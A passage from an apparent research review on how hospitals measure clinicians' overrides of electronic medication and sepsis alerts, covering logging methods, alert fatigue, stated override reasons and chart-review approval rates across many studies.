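| Year published | Acceptance by clicks | Acceptance by event analysis | Override rate, clicks → events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 18% | 47% | 82% → 53% |
| 2014 | 26% | 41% | 74% → 59% |
| 2017 | 40% | 66% | 60% → 34% |

Switching between counting clicks and event analysis changed the override rate by 15 to 29 percentage points. Counting clicks tends to overstate overrides because it misses corrections made after the alert window closes, while event analysis tends to understate them because it attributes to the alert changes that the prescriber would have made anyway. Hussain and colleagues recommend event analysis because it also works for alerts without buttons, but they warn against comparing rates from the two methods.

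The results of event analysis can also reflect other people's actions. Some systems send the alert to a pharmacist, who then phones the prescriber, so the only sign that the prescriber accepted the advice is a changed order. In the studies that used event analysis, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice from pop-ups that interrupted them and 62% of advice delivered in other ways, such as through a pharmacist. Pharmacists may have filtered out bad alerts before calling, so the higher rate doesn't show that prescribers paid more attention.

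Override and acceptance counts depend partly on which buttons an alert window offers. If the window includes a shortcut for lowering the dose, a correction that prescribers would otherwise make later happens in the window and counts as an acceptance. Some researchers also count a click on "acknowledge" as an acceptance, although the button changes nothing. Hussain and colleagues exclude these clicks because prescribers tired of alerts may use the button just to get past them.

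Data from Duke University's health system show how much an acceptance rate could depend on what counts as acceptance. In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) studied 1.2 million pop-up alerts of the 75 most common kinds. Clinicians accepted or acknowledged about half of the inpatient alerts, and modified an order in response to fewer than 3%. The 3% isn't the true acceptance rate, because many of these alerts asked for something other than a change to an order, such as a patient's weight. However, the 50% includes clicks that may not have led to any action.

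Repeat firings also raise the override rate. Suppose 100 patients each trigger one alert, and doctors accept 40 and override 60. Doctors change the orders for the 40 accepted alerts, so those alerts don't fire again. The other 60 prescriptions continue, and doctors override the same alert at each of three renewals. The log now contains 240 overrides and 40 acceptances, an override rate of 86%, although doctors rejected the advice for only 60% of patients. In Birmingham, the 9,111 patients with allergy alerts had an average of 11 each.

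The logged override rate can also be too low when doctors withdraw an order and later re-enter it. In Seoul, a chart review revealed such overrides that the log had missed.

Passive alerts often produce no click to count. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports an override rate of 63.8%, inferred from orders, for 102,887 alerts in an emergency department. At Heidelberg University Hospital, doctors have to open a separate window to see alerts, and the system doesn't record whether they have viewed one. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared the alerts displayed in successive 24-hour periods. It classed an alert as "absent" if it disappeared after a change to the prescription and as "persistent" if it stayed until the prescription ended or the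 patient left.

Of 11,428 alerts, 56% became absent, including 81% of those about drug interactions. If an alert that persisted counts as overridden, Heidelberg's override rate for interaction alerts was 19%, compared with 95% in Bryant and colleagues' study. This gap may overstate any difference in how attentive the doctors were, since those in Heidelberg may have changed a drug because it caused side effects or because the treatment plan called for it, without opening the alert window. Bittmann and colleagues had no comparison group without alerts, so they couldn't tell how many of the changes would have happened anyway. They also left out 2,284 alerts about one-time prescriptions, because there was no later period in which to look for a change. The count therefore excludes single risky doses given despite a warning.

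### Alerts closed in under three seconds

How long an alert stays open might help show whether anyone read it. From June 2015 to November 2016, clinicians at Duke closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. These figures exclude drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, for which Elias and colleagues couldn't calculate accurate times. Most of the alerts they timed concerned missing information or forgotten tasks, so the results may not apply to the drug alerts that dominate most override counts.

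Clinicians may close alerts quickly because they don't read them. Elias and colleagues think this is likely for many of the alerts closed in under two seconds, which made up 26% of inpatient alerts. Clinicians may also recognise a familiar message at once and already know what to do. When Duke introduced a new alert about high blood pressure, the median time it stayed open fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds in the third, and stayed there. The drop could mean that clinicians had learned what the alert said or that they had learned to ignore it.

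Two other details from Duke fit both interpretations. Clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on patient-safety alerts and 2.6 seconds on the rest, which suggests that they could tell the two kinds apart. But safety alerts were rarer and more often required typing or a change to an order, so they would have taken longer anyway. Clinicians also accepted inpatient alerts about as quickly as they canceled them (medians of 2.2 and 2.5 seconds). If fast overrides are a sign that clinicians didn't read the alerts, then fast acceptances are too.

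To find out which interpretation is right, researchers need to know whether fast responses are more often wrong. Baysari and colleagues could check this because they knew the right response to every alert in their simulation. The 127 participants, all university students, first prescribed drugs with few, some or many alerts, and then all received the same ten alerts. Students who had seen few alerts spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each of the ten, and those who had seen many spent 10.2 seconds. Both groups responded correctly about 86% of the time, and across all the students, time spent on an alert was not significantly associated with a correct response.

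In this experiment, students who had seen many alerts spent a third less time on each without making noticeably more mistakes. But they had never prescribed before, and even they took far longer than most clinicians at Duke, so the experiment can't show whether a doctor who closes an alert in two seconds has understood it.

### Measuring alert fatigue

High override rates and short viewing times are often taken as signs of alert fatigue, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. For *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues looked for existing measures in systematic reviews, which they expected to contain clear definitions. Only one review gave explicit criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue was present. It measured fatigue by the number of alerts, which is a suspected cause of fatigue rather than its effect on clinicians.

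Ray and colleagues then widened the search to any statistic about alerts or responses to them, and included 22 reviews. Twelve (54.5%) reported the number of alerts, 10 (45.5%) the override rate, 10 (45.5%) the acceptance rate and seven (31.8%) alert precision. Only three (13.6%) reported whether the overrides were appropriate, which is the statistic closest to measuring error. These percentages describe what reviews report rather than what hospitals measure, and some primary studies may appear in several reviews.

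Ray and colleagues argue that comparing override rates across types of alert could help identify fatigue. If clinicians are too fatigued to consider an alert's content, they should override all types at similarly high rates, and most of the inappropriate overrides should then be of the most relevant type. If the rates differ, clinicians are apparently responding to something about the alerts.

In a study of US outpatient prescribing, drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, prescribers overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts and 85% of alerts suggesting a drug from the approved list. Ray and colleagues suggest that prescribers may have underestimated the importance of interaction alerts in particular, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed.

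The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If clinicians are fatigued, a hospital should make its alerts more specific so that fewer fire. If clinicians are misjudging one type of alert, the hospital may do better to show more clearly how severe the danger is. Making that type more specific could do harm, because the software might then miss dangerous cases.

The argument is useful, but similar override rates are good evidence of inattention only if some types of alert are known to be right much more often than others. Otherwise, the rates may be similar because the alerts are equally unreliable.

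In the Birmingham data, patients had already received the drug in 70% of the allergy alerts, which suggests that many of the alerts were false alarms. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts with an earlier dose on record and 98.8% of those without. If they were overriding because the patient had already received the drug, the second rate should have been lower. The similar rates look more like automatic clicking, one of the explanations considered in the study. However, 90% of all the alerts fired for a drug other than the one on the patient's allergy list, so a careful prescriber might also have overridden most of the alerts in both groups. At Sanford Health, the override rate did depend on earlier use, so clinicians there were at least not treating all the alerts alike.

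Different override rates for different alerts don't rule out fatigue either. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a 2018 review, quotes a definition of alert fatigue as declining responsiveness to a particular type of alert after repeated exposure to it. By that definition, clinicians could be fatigued by duplicate-drug alerts and still read rare ones carefully, so fatigue itself would make the override rates differ. In the Riyadh data, doctors overrode nearly all of the most common alerts and a much smaller share of some rare ones. This fits the fatigue explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the rare alerts were more useful.

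Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue by how far the rate of appropriate responses falls below an established baseline. The fall would have to be sustained and statistically significant after allowing for other influences, such as seasonal workload, and its size would show how severe the fatigue was. They call the proposal hypothetical and say it needs testing, for instance by checking whether such falls coincide with more alerts, less relevant alerts, or signs of mental overload and distrust.

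The share of appropriate responses would be a better measure than the override rate because it accounts for whether responses were right. But like total error, when most alerts are wrong, it can improve if staff ignore the system. Suppose 10% of alerts are correct, and clinicians override 30% of the correct alerts and accept 20% of the wrong ones. They respond appropriately 79% of the time, but would reach 90% by overriding everything. Researchers could avoid this problem by tracking responses to correct alerts separately, though they would need to review enough correct alerts both at baseline and later.

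### What the counts are good for

Counts directly measure how many alerts clinicians have to deal with. In Riyadh, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders, which is a heavy load whether or not the alerts were right. At Duke, the median clinician saw 12 alerts a month, but the busiest 5% averaged 169 and received 41% of all the alerts. A hospital that wants to reduce interruptions can use such counts to decide where to start and to check afterwards whether the number fell.

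Counts can also help staff find broken or useless alerts, though they don't show what is wrong with them. Among roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 accounted for about half of all overrides. One fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record of an emergency patient. Another fired when physicians began checking a patient's home medications before the pharmacists had finished their part. Three of the 11 stood out because their override counts had suddenly risen.

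Administrators and clinicians may also disagree about whether an alert has failed if clinicians almost always override it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. Clinicians wanted alerts that changed treatment, improved patients' outcomes and had high acceptance rates.

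None of these uses requires knowing which overrides were mistakes, but calculating an error rate does. In Birmingham, prescribers overrode about 8,000 alerts that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction. If most of those patients had already taken the drug safely, or were allergic only to a related drug, nearly all of the overrides may have been correct. But if 5% of the overridden alerts were right, prescribers made about 400 mistakes, any of which could have been fatal. The log would show the same 98.5% override rate in both cases.

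## Reasons clinicians give for overriding

Many record systems prompt clinicians to give a reason when they override an alert. If these reasons were reliable, an analyst could use them to separate correct overrides from mistaken ones without reviewing patients' charts. Researchers have checked some of the reasons against patients' records, and other researchers have asked clinicians how they respond to alerts.

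### What clinicians enter

Clinicians either pick a reason from a menu (a coded reason) or type one as free text. In both cases they do this in the middle of another task, often with an order on hold until the alert closes.

Many of the override entries contain almost no information. At the two Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, doctors gave no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. They typed something for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those 13,461 entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

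Prescribers can leave an override unexplained even when the system requires a reason. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices in Boston, prescribers had to choose a coded reason before they could continue. Those who chose "other" were supposed to explain, but they left the explanation blank in 80 of 98 cases.

When clinicians pick a more specific reason, they often state what they will do next. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, 661 of the 742 overrides of a blood-pressure alert (89%) came with a plan, such as repeating the measurement or reviewing the chart. At a Saudi hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose in 60% of 6,551 overrides. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override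 reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that the menus of override reasons also emphasized future actions. Other menu options let clinicians defer to a colleague, who often couldn't see the entry, and some had nothing to do with drug interactions.

### Promises checked against the chart

A clinician's promise to monitor the patient can make an override reasonable only if the monitoring happens. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* first screened 496 overrides for dangerous drug combinations. For those that passed, it then searched the charts for evidence that the stated reason was true.

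| Reason chosen | Overrides | Passed screening | Supported by the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 80 | 70 (88%) |

When prescribers overrode a warning by saying they would monitor the patient, they ordered the test in time in only about a third of the cases checked. The invented doctor who overrode the clarithromycin warning gave the same reason, so that log entry is poor evidence that anyone watched for muscle damage. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and others may order the test in time more often.

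The two higher figures are less reassuring than they look. Reviewers accepted "already tolerated" if the patient had taken the newer drug for five half-lives, roughly the time a drug needs to reach a steady level in the body. This shows that the patient had taken both drugs long enough for a problem to appear, but not that none did. For the blank "other" entries, reviewers looked for any plausible reason in the notes, which may not have been the prescriber's actual reason.

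All the overrides in the last two rows passed the screening because the study sent them straight to chart review based on the reason the clinician chose. The study then counted them as appropriate. Because the reason helped produce the verdict, an analyst can't use that study's verdicts to show that "already tolerated" is a trustworthy reason.

### "Inaccurate warning"

The override reason "Inaccurate warning" is close to a direct judgment of the alert. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined its use in six intensive care units at a US academic hospital over five months of 2016. Clinicians could override an alert without explanation or choose from up to six coded reasons, but they couldn't add a comment if they chose a code. They chose "Inaccurate warning" for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1.0%), and only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode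 alerts used it.

The researchers reviewed the 93 of these overrides that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions. A clinical pharmacist and a research assistant each read the patient's chart, and a physician settled the cases they couldn't agree on. They judged an override inappropriate if the alert was accurate and relevant and warned of something that could harm the patient. The two reviewers agreed 94% of the time.

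| Alert type | Overrides reviewed | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 61 (66%) |

Clinicians were usually right to override allergy warnings. In 30 cases the patient had already tolerated the drug, and in five the software had matched the wrong ingredient. In one of those five, somebody had recorded a severe reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about the heart drug amiodarone.

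The zero for interactions may partly reflect a disagreement about the word "inaccurate". Reviewers counted an interaction as a danger however rare the harm, and by that standard hardly any interaction warning is inaccurate. Most of the 15 concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Intensive care staff watch their patients closely, so they may have meant that the danger was under control and picked the nearest option on the menu. Nobody interviewed them, so it's unclear whether they misjudged the risk or made a defensible decision and labelled it badly.

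The bigger problem is that few overrides carry the label. If clinicians had applied it to every inaccurate alert they overrode, about 99% of the overridden alerts would have been accurate, yet the study cites earlier work in which eight of nine drug-interaction alerts were unhelpful. Clinicians must have dismissed many bad alerts with some other reason or none. The reviewers didn't examine the other 26,233 overrides, so the 66% applies only to overrides with this rarely used label and can't serve as an estimate for overriding in general.

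Clinicians rarely chose "Inaccurate warning", and even the resident who used it most gave it for only 39% of their own overrides. This suggests that they chose it deliberately, not by default. A hospital looking for faulty alerts could reasonably start with the ones overridden for this reason.

### Angry comments and broken rules

Free text is more useful for finding faults in the software. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues pursued this idea in *Cranky comments* (2019) after a student at Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that includes the Boston practices above, noticed how annoyed some override comments sounded. Of 282 alert rules that fired between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic.

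The review found 62 broken rules, each of which had fired at least once when its own logic should have prevented it. Another 13 didn't account for important information in the chart. One user wrote "He is on beta blocker!" about a rule that recommended a beta blocker for heart patients who were already taking one, carvedilol. The software had filed carvedilol under a different drug class.

Some override comments make a factual claim about the patient at the time of the alert, which anyone with access to the chart can check. If the claim is true, the override was correct. A comment like "will monitor" can't be checked until later, and "physician approved override" can't be checked at all.

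The tone of the comments was a better guide to faulty rules than their number. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often users commented, the faulty ones came no nearer the top than in a random order. When they ranked them by the share of comments containing angry words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 rules were faulty, compared with about 12 expected by chance. With a trained text classifier, 17 of the top 20 were faulty. *Cranky comments* recommends reading every comment where possible, and *Why do users override alerts?* explores using a large language model to summarise them.

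Comments occasionally allow a rough estimate of alert precision. Users complained that a low-potassium warning appeared for patients with normal potassium. The rule was firing whenever the laboratory had entered text, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After the repair, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. If all the alerts that disappeared were false, at most 49% of the alerts before the repair were correct.

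That finding is about one rule, though, and a rule counted as broken even if it misfired only once in the sample. Such a rule may have been right nearly all the rest of the time, so an analyst can't treat every override of a broken rule as correct. The review also left out 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. Clinicians may have found nothing wrong with those rules, or may not have bothered to complain.

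### Overriding as a habit

Asking clinicians why they overrode an alert assumes they had a reason. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) argues that with enough repetition, overriding becomes an automatic response to the alert window. Clinicians click past it with little conscious intention, much as people dismiss cookie notices. The evidence came from field observations and interviews with doctors. Baysari and colleagues, the same research group, describe shadowing doctors on ward rounds where about half of all medication orders triggered an alert. The doctors overrode most of the alerts and rarely read them.

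In the group's later experiment, students were 4.5 times as likely to respond correctly to an alert when the right response was to override it as when the right response was to cancel the order. This is consistent with a tendency to override alerts regardless of their content. But the students had a list of drugs to prescribe and instructions to work quickly, so they had a reason to push orders through even without a habit of overriding.

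Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tested the idea on a hospital log. They chose a new alert at a Singapore hospital campus that reminded doctors to review whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Because nobody had seen it before March 2017, they could follow each of 1,152 physicians from the first exposure. They gave every physician a habit strength, *H*, that started at 0 and changed after each alert:

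*H*(next) = *H* + α(*a* − *H*)

Here *a* is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, one dismissal raises *H* to 0.1, a second to 0.19, and ten in a row to about 0.65. If the physician does not dismiss the next alert, *H* falls to about 0.59.

Physicians dismissed 91.2% of the 66,049 alerts, and dismissed 72.5% within three seconds. Their average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 at the sixtieth. When *H* was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, even when Wang and colleagues compared each physician only with themselves. The pattern held from interns to senior specialists.

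It's less clear that *H* measures habit. It is a weighted average of the physician's past responses, and past dismissals would also predict future ones if the physician was making the same sensible decision each time. A dismissed alert came back whenever the physician reopened the chart, so a physician saw it about eight times per patient on average. A physician who knew on Monday that the catheter had to stay could reasonably dismiss the alert all week. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the number of alerts per patient but not for whether the catheter was needed, and they don't claim to have shown that habit caused the dismissals.

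Physicians could have stopped the reminders by recording why the catheter should stay, but they mostly didn't. This fits the habit explanation fairly well, since taking a few seconds to enter a reason would have prevented many later interruptions. As a result, the log contains no reason for nine in ten alerts.

If the hypothesis is even partly right, a correct override may involve no judgement. When most alerts are wrong, a doctor who clicks past all of them will usually be correct, and reviewers might mistake that for good judgement. Choosing a reason could become part of the same routine, and then a plausible reason wouldn't show that the doctor had thought about the patient.

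### What clinicians say when asked

Interviews allow longer answers than a menu, but from fewer people. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, researchers emailed about 444 clinicians at a Boston hospital, got four positive replies, and recruited 11 more clinicians through colleagues' suggestions. These 15 clinicians, nine of them residents, may have held stronger views than most. The residents may also have been more guarded because an attending physician conducted the interviews.

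Clinicians' accounts explain some puzzling log entries. One clinician described clicking through alerts when trying to enter orders quickly. Another said that users may be able to clear an alert by answering "yes" when asked whether something is a problem and signing, without going back to fix it. The log could then show agreement even though nothing changed. A third sometimes wrote a note to the pharmacy explaining an override, but the note had no effect on the software and the alert kept appearing.

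Sometimes none of the reasons on the menu is accurate. Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed trainee doctors about the Pennsylvania sepsis alert in March 2022 and received 92 replies from 673 trainees. Of the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful, 46 complained that it fired for patients already on sepsis treatment. The alert had no option for this, and 23 asked for one. A doctor treating such a patient could open the chart without responding or pick a false reason, and either way the log would be misleading because the patient was already getting the right care.

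The screen also didn't show what each option would do. Documenting a reason silenced the alert for a time, but 36 of the 80 trainees who were familiar with the alert didn't know they could suppress it. Some doctors may therefore have left out a reason because they saw no benefit in giving one. The survey had a response rate of 14%, so it can't show how common any of this was across the hospital.

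Prescribers surveyed for *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* said they overrode alerts that were clinically irrelevant, no longer applicable or already covered by monitoring, and the alert data showed the same problems. For example, the software warned about two anticoagulants prescribed within 14 days of each other even when the patient never took them together. The data support the prescribers' general complaint but don't establish that any particular override was right.

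### Actions that leave no trace in the response field

Clinicians also use alerts in ways that a response button can't record. Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses about TREWS, the machine-learning sepsis tool, at a community hospital in the Johns Hopkins study. Physicians described checking the patient at the bedside before deciding whether they agreed with an alert. Emergency staff used alerts to decide whom to see next, and a nurse described getting a doctor to see flagged patients sooner. If the doctor then dismissed the alert, the log would record a rejection even though the alert had changed the patient's care.

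Alerts can also affect care through conversation, even when they are overridden. In the Pennsylvania survey, 27 of the 80 trainees said nurses had also told them about a patient's sepsis alert, so a doctor might act on the nurse's message and later click past the pop-up. Baysari and colleagues cite observations of prescribers who overrode a drug alert but then discussed its content with the patient. An analyst who treats every override as ignored advice would miss all of these effects.

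### Using reasons to choose which charts to review

Stated reasons still help with sampling. Suppose a log holds 1,000 overrides, of which 600 are marked "will monitor", 300 have no reason and 100 are marked "inaccurate". Reviewers check 50 from each group and find mistakes in 40%, 20% and 10% of them. Weighting by group size gives an estimate of 240 + 60 + 10 = 310 mistaken overrides, or 31%. Sampling by reason ensures that small groups get enough attention, and the estimate doesn't depend on the reasons being true. Reasons could also help sort overrides by cause, as Singh and colleagues propose. But reviewers have to include the blank entries, which in Riyadh made up more than a third of the total.

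The reason a clinician enters can't replace the review because it comes from the person whose possible error is in question. A doctor who misunderstood a warning will sincerely enter the reason that seemed right at the time. One who never read the warning is unlikely to say so, and the intensive care menu had no option for that.

Clinicians usually give no reason when they accept an alert. The Boston system required prescribers to give a reason for overriding an interaction alert, but they could comply by cancelling the order without explanation. HL7's feedback format also allows reasons only for overrides. Researchers therefore cannot use the reason field as a starting point for finding mistaken acceptances.

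Interviews don't fill this gap well. Physicians interviewed by Henry and colleagues said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with TREWS, and that an alert might suggest another diagnosis without swaying them. Yet several clinicians worried about over-reliance on automated tools, and one reported seeing people stop assessing patients and simply follow a tool's instructions. People may notice over-reliance more easily in colleagues than in themselves.

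## Chart reviews of overridden and accepted drug alerts

To find out which overrides were mistakes, researchers usually review the patients' charts. This is slow, so they cover hundreds of alerts, occasionally a few thousand, and nearly always only overrides. The share of overrides they judge appropriate ranges from almost none to all. Much of that variation comes from differences in the alerts and the reviewers' criteria, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean the doctors were more careful.

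### How reviewers reach a verdict

Cho and colleagues followed the usual steps in their study of kidney-related drug alerts. They sampled 300 of 3,221 overrides in outpatient practices. Six physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote the criteria and revised them until they agreed on more than 90% of 50 test cases. A researcher then extracted the relevant information from each patient's record, an attending physician reviewed the case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements.

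The reviewers checked six months of test results to see whether the patient's kidney function had fallen steadily or only dipped. They also searched the notes for evidence supporting the prescriber's stated reason, and the medication history for any substitute the patient had already tried. Most of the overrides they approved involved a temporary dip or a result close to the alert's threshold.

Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Cho and colleagues report a κ of 0.93, and *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives a range of 0.79 to 0.97. A high κ shows that reviewers applied the criteria the same way, but the criteria may still be poor. If the criteria are too lenient, two careful reviewers will approve the same bad overrides.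 Reviewers may also agree more when they don't work separately. In the kidney study, the physician reviewed each case after the researcher had picked out the relevant information.

Reviewers may call an override appropriate because the alert was wrong, or because the alert was right but the clinician had a good reason to go ahead anyway. In a study of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reviewers approved overrides for patients receiving only comfort care, as long as the doses were reasonable, though the alerts might have described the danger correctly. The share of overrides judged appropriate therefore isn't the same as the share of overridden alerts that were wrong.

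### Scoring the alert and the response separately

Allison McCoy and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published a framework in 2012 that deals with this problem by having reviewers give two verdicts on each case. They decide whether the system should have displayed the alert, and whether the clinician responded appropriately, taking into account how urgently the patient needed a change. The two verdicts produce four outcomes:

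| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appropriate | Success | Provider nonadherence |
| Alert inappropriate | Justifiable override | Unintended adverse consequence |

Nonadherence corresponds to a mistaken override, and an unintended adverse consequence corresponds to a mistaken acceptance. Someone who reviews a sample of both accepted and overridden alerts can therefore supply all the information missing from the log.

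McCoy's team tried the framework on 487 alerts about drugs for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a news report, reviewers judged 391 of the alerts appropriate and 96 false positives. Providers at first overrode 400. Even if those included all 96 false positives, providers overrode at least 304 of the 391 appropriate alerts, or 78%. Yet reviewers found only 82 of the 487 responses inappropriate. If all 82 were responses to appropriate alerts, the miss rate would be 21%.

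The difference between 78% and 21% depends largely on how long after the alert a provider's action still counts as a response. Providers changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours, and when they made a change before the patient went home, they took a median of 13 hours. Many of these cases would count as misses if judged by the first click, but a reviewer who follows the chart may decide that the provider acted soon enough. An error rate for this task therefore needs a deadline, which should depend on how quickly the drug can do harm.

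Whether an alert counts as appropriate also depends on the criterion reviewers use. Alsaidan and colleagues had two clinical pharmacists review 307 overrides in Riyadh. The pharmacists judged 246 of the alerts (80%) appropriately displayed, meaning that they fired in line with their own rules. They also judged 244 of the overrides (79%) appropriate given the patient's situation. At least 183 alerts must therefore have been both appropriately displayed and appropriately overridden. For example, all 40 egg-allergy alerts were appropriately displayed, and physicians were right to override 38 of them.

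For these alerts, "appropriate" means that the software worked as its designers intended. That helps in finding faults but doesn't measure alert precision, because the advice could still be wrong for the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) separately rates whether an alert's content is appropriate and whether it is relevant to the patient, using alerts from a German university hospital.

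### What reviewers found when they looked at overrides

Many of the best-known chart reviews come from the Boston hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's. In its outpatient practices, prescribers saw 157,483 alerts between 2009 and 2011 and overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers checked 600 of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for kidney alerts.

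A similar study covered three years of inpatient care at a 793-bed hospital. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. That rate was 98% for duplicate drugs and 96.5% for allergies, but only 26.4% for age-related advice and 2.2% for kidney-related advice.

Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied alerts for drug interactions that specialists considered especially dangerous. Prescribers at a US academic health centre saw 16,011 of these alerts in a year and overrode 95.7%. Reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides they checked to be appropriate.

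| Overrides reviewed | Number | Share reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney alerts, outpatients (Cho and colleagues) | 289 | 29.4% |
| High-priority interactions (Edrees and colleagues) | 564 | 45.4% |
| Several alert types, Boston outpatients | 600 | 53% |
| Interactions, Boston primary care (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*) | 496 | 68.2% |
| Several alert types, Riyadh (Alsaidan and colleagues) | 307 | 79.5% |
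| Several alert types, Boston intensive care | 2,448 | 81.6% |

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies it covers. Both figures cover narrow groups of alerts. The low one is from Cho and colleagues' kidney study, and the high one is for outpatient allergy alerts. An average across these studies would mean little because it would depend on how often each kind of alert happened to be studied.

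The charts often show why an override was right. In the Boston intensive care units, the largest group of overridden exact allergy matches was the 99 involving acetaminophen (paracetamol). The allergy list named acetaminophen alone in only 10 of these. In the rest, it named a combination of acetaminophen and another drug, such as oxycodone, which may have caused the reaction. Some alerts about two blood thinners appeared because a doctor was replacing one with the other and the software still counted the old drug as active.

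### Why the figures differ so much

Kidney alerts show how much an approval rate can change even within one hospital group.

| Patients and period | Alerts overridden | Overrides reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatients, 2009–2012 | Not given | 2.2% |
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 | 78.0% | 12% |
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 (Cho and colleagues) | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Intensive care, 2009–2011 | 74.4% | 27% |
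| Intensive care, 2016–2017 | 97.1% | 87.5% |

The jump in intensive care, from 27% to 87.5%, followed a change of software. In 2015 the hospital replaced its own record system, whose alerts its staff had refined over the years, with a commercial one, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Half of the kidney overrides in the later study concerned electrolytes such as potassium chloride. The old system had no active alerts of this kind, which the researchers considered clinically insignificant. Doctors overrode far more kidney alerts, and a much larger share of those overrides was appropriate, because so many of the new alerts were useless.

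A high approval rate can therefore be a sign of bad alerts. Suppose clinicians override half of the right alerts and 95% of the wrong ones, regardless of how many alerts are right. If 70% of alerts are right, clinicians will make 35 mistaken overrides and 28.5 correct ones per 100 alerts, so reviewers will approve 45% of overrides. If only 10% are right, clinicians will make 5 mistaken overrides and 85.5 correct ones, and reviewers will approve 94%, even though the clinicians are no better at telling right alerts from wrong ones.

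The two outpatient figures, 12% and 29.4%, come from the same hospital group, three-year period and type of alert, with almost identical override rates, so software can't explain the gap. Cho and colleagues sampled only prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts (40 of 584), and took two-thirds of their sample from the 25 who overrode most often. The reviewers also used different criteria. Either difference could matter, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

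Reviewers' criteria clearly matter when a patient has taken the drug before. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* approved an override if the prescriber chose "already tolerated" as the reason. Cho and colleagues' reviewers approved 58 (32%) of the 180 kidney alert overrides that gave a similar reason. They wanted evidence that the patient's kidney function had been stable, and often couldn't find it. A patient who has taken metformin, a diabetes drug, for years without trouble may still be at growing risk if their kidneys are failing.

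The contrast is even larger for interaction alerts. The review's table gives an approval rate of 12% for interaction overrides in the study of 600 outpatient overrides, while *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports 68.2% for primary care practices in the same group and period. In a study of MedGuard, which checks prescriptions against patients' diagnoses, reviewers compared the orders with a standard drug reference and treatment guidelines and approved only 2.2% of 545 overrides. Reviewers who mainly check whether a prescription follows the reference book will tend to reject sensible exceptions, although MedGuard's alerts may also have been unusually accurate.

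Sampling can also change the overall approval rate. Edrees and colleagues reviewed all 193 overrides of the most severe interactions and a sample of 371 from the other 15,125. Reviewers approved one override (0.5%) in the first group and 68.7% of the second. The severe interactions made up a third of the reviewed cases but only about 1% of all overrides, so they lowered the combined rate to 45.4%. Weighting each group by its real size gives a rate of about 68%.

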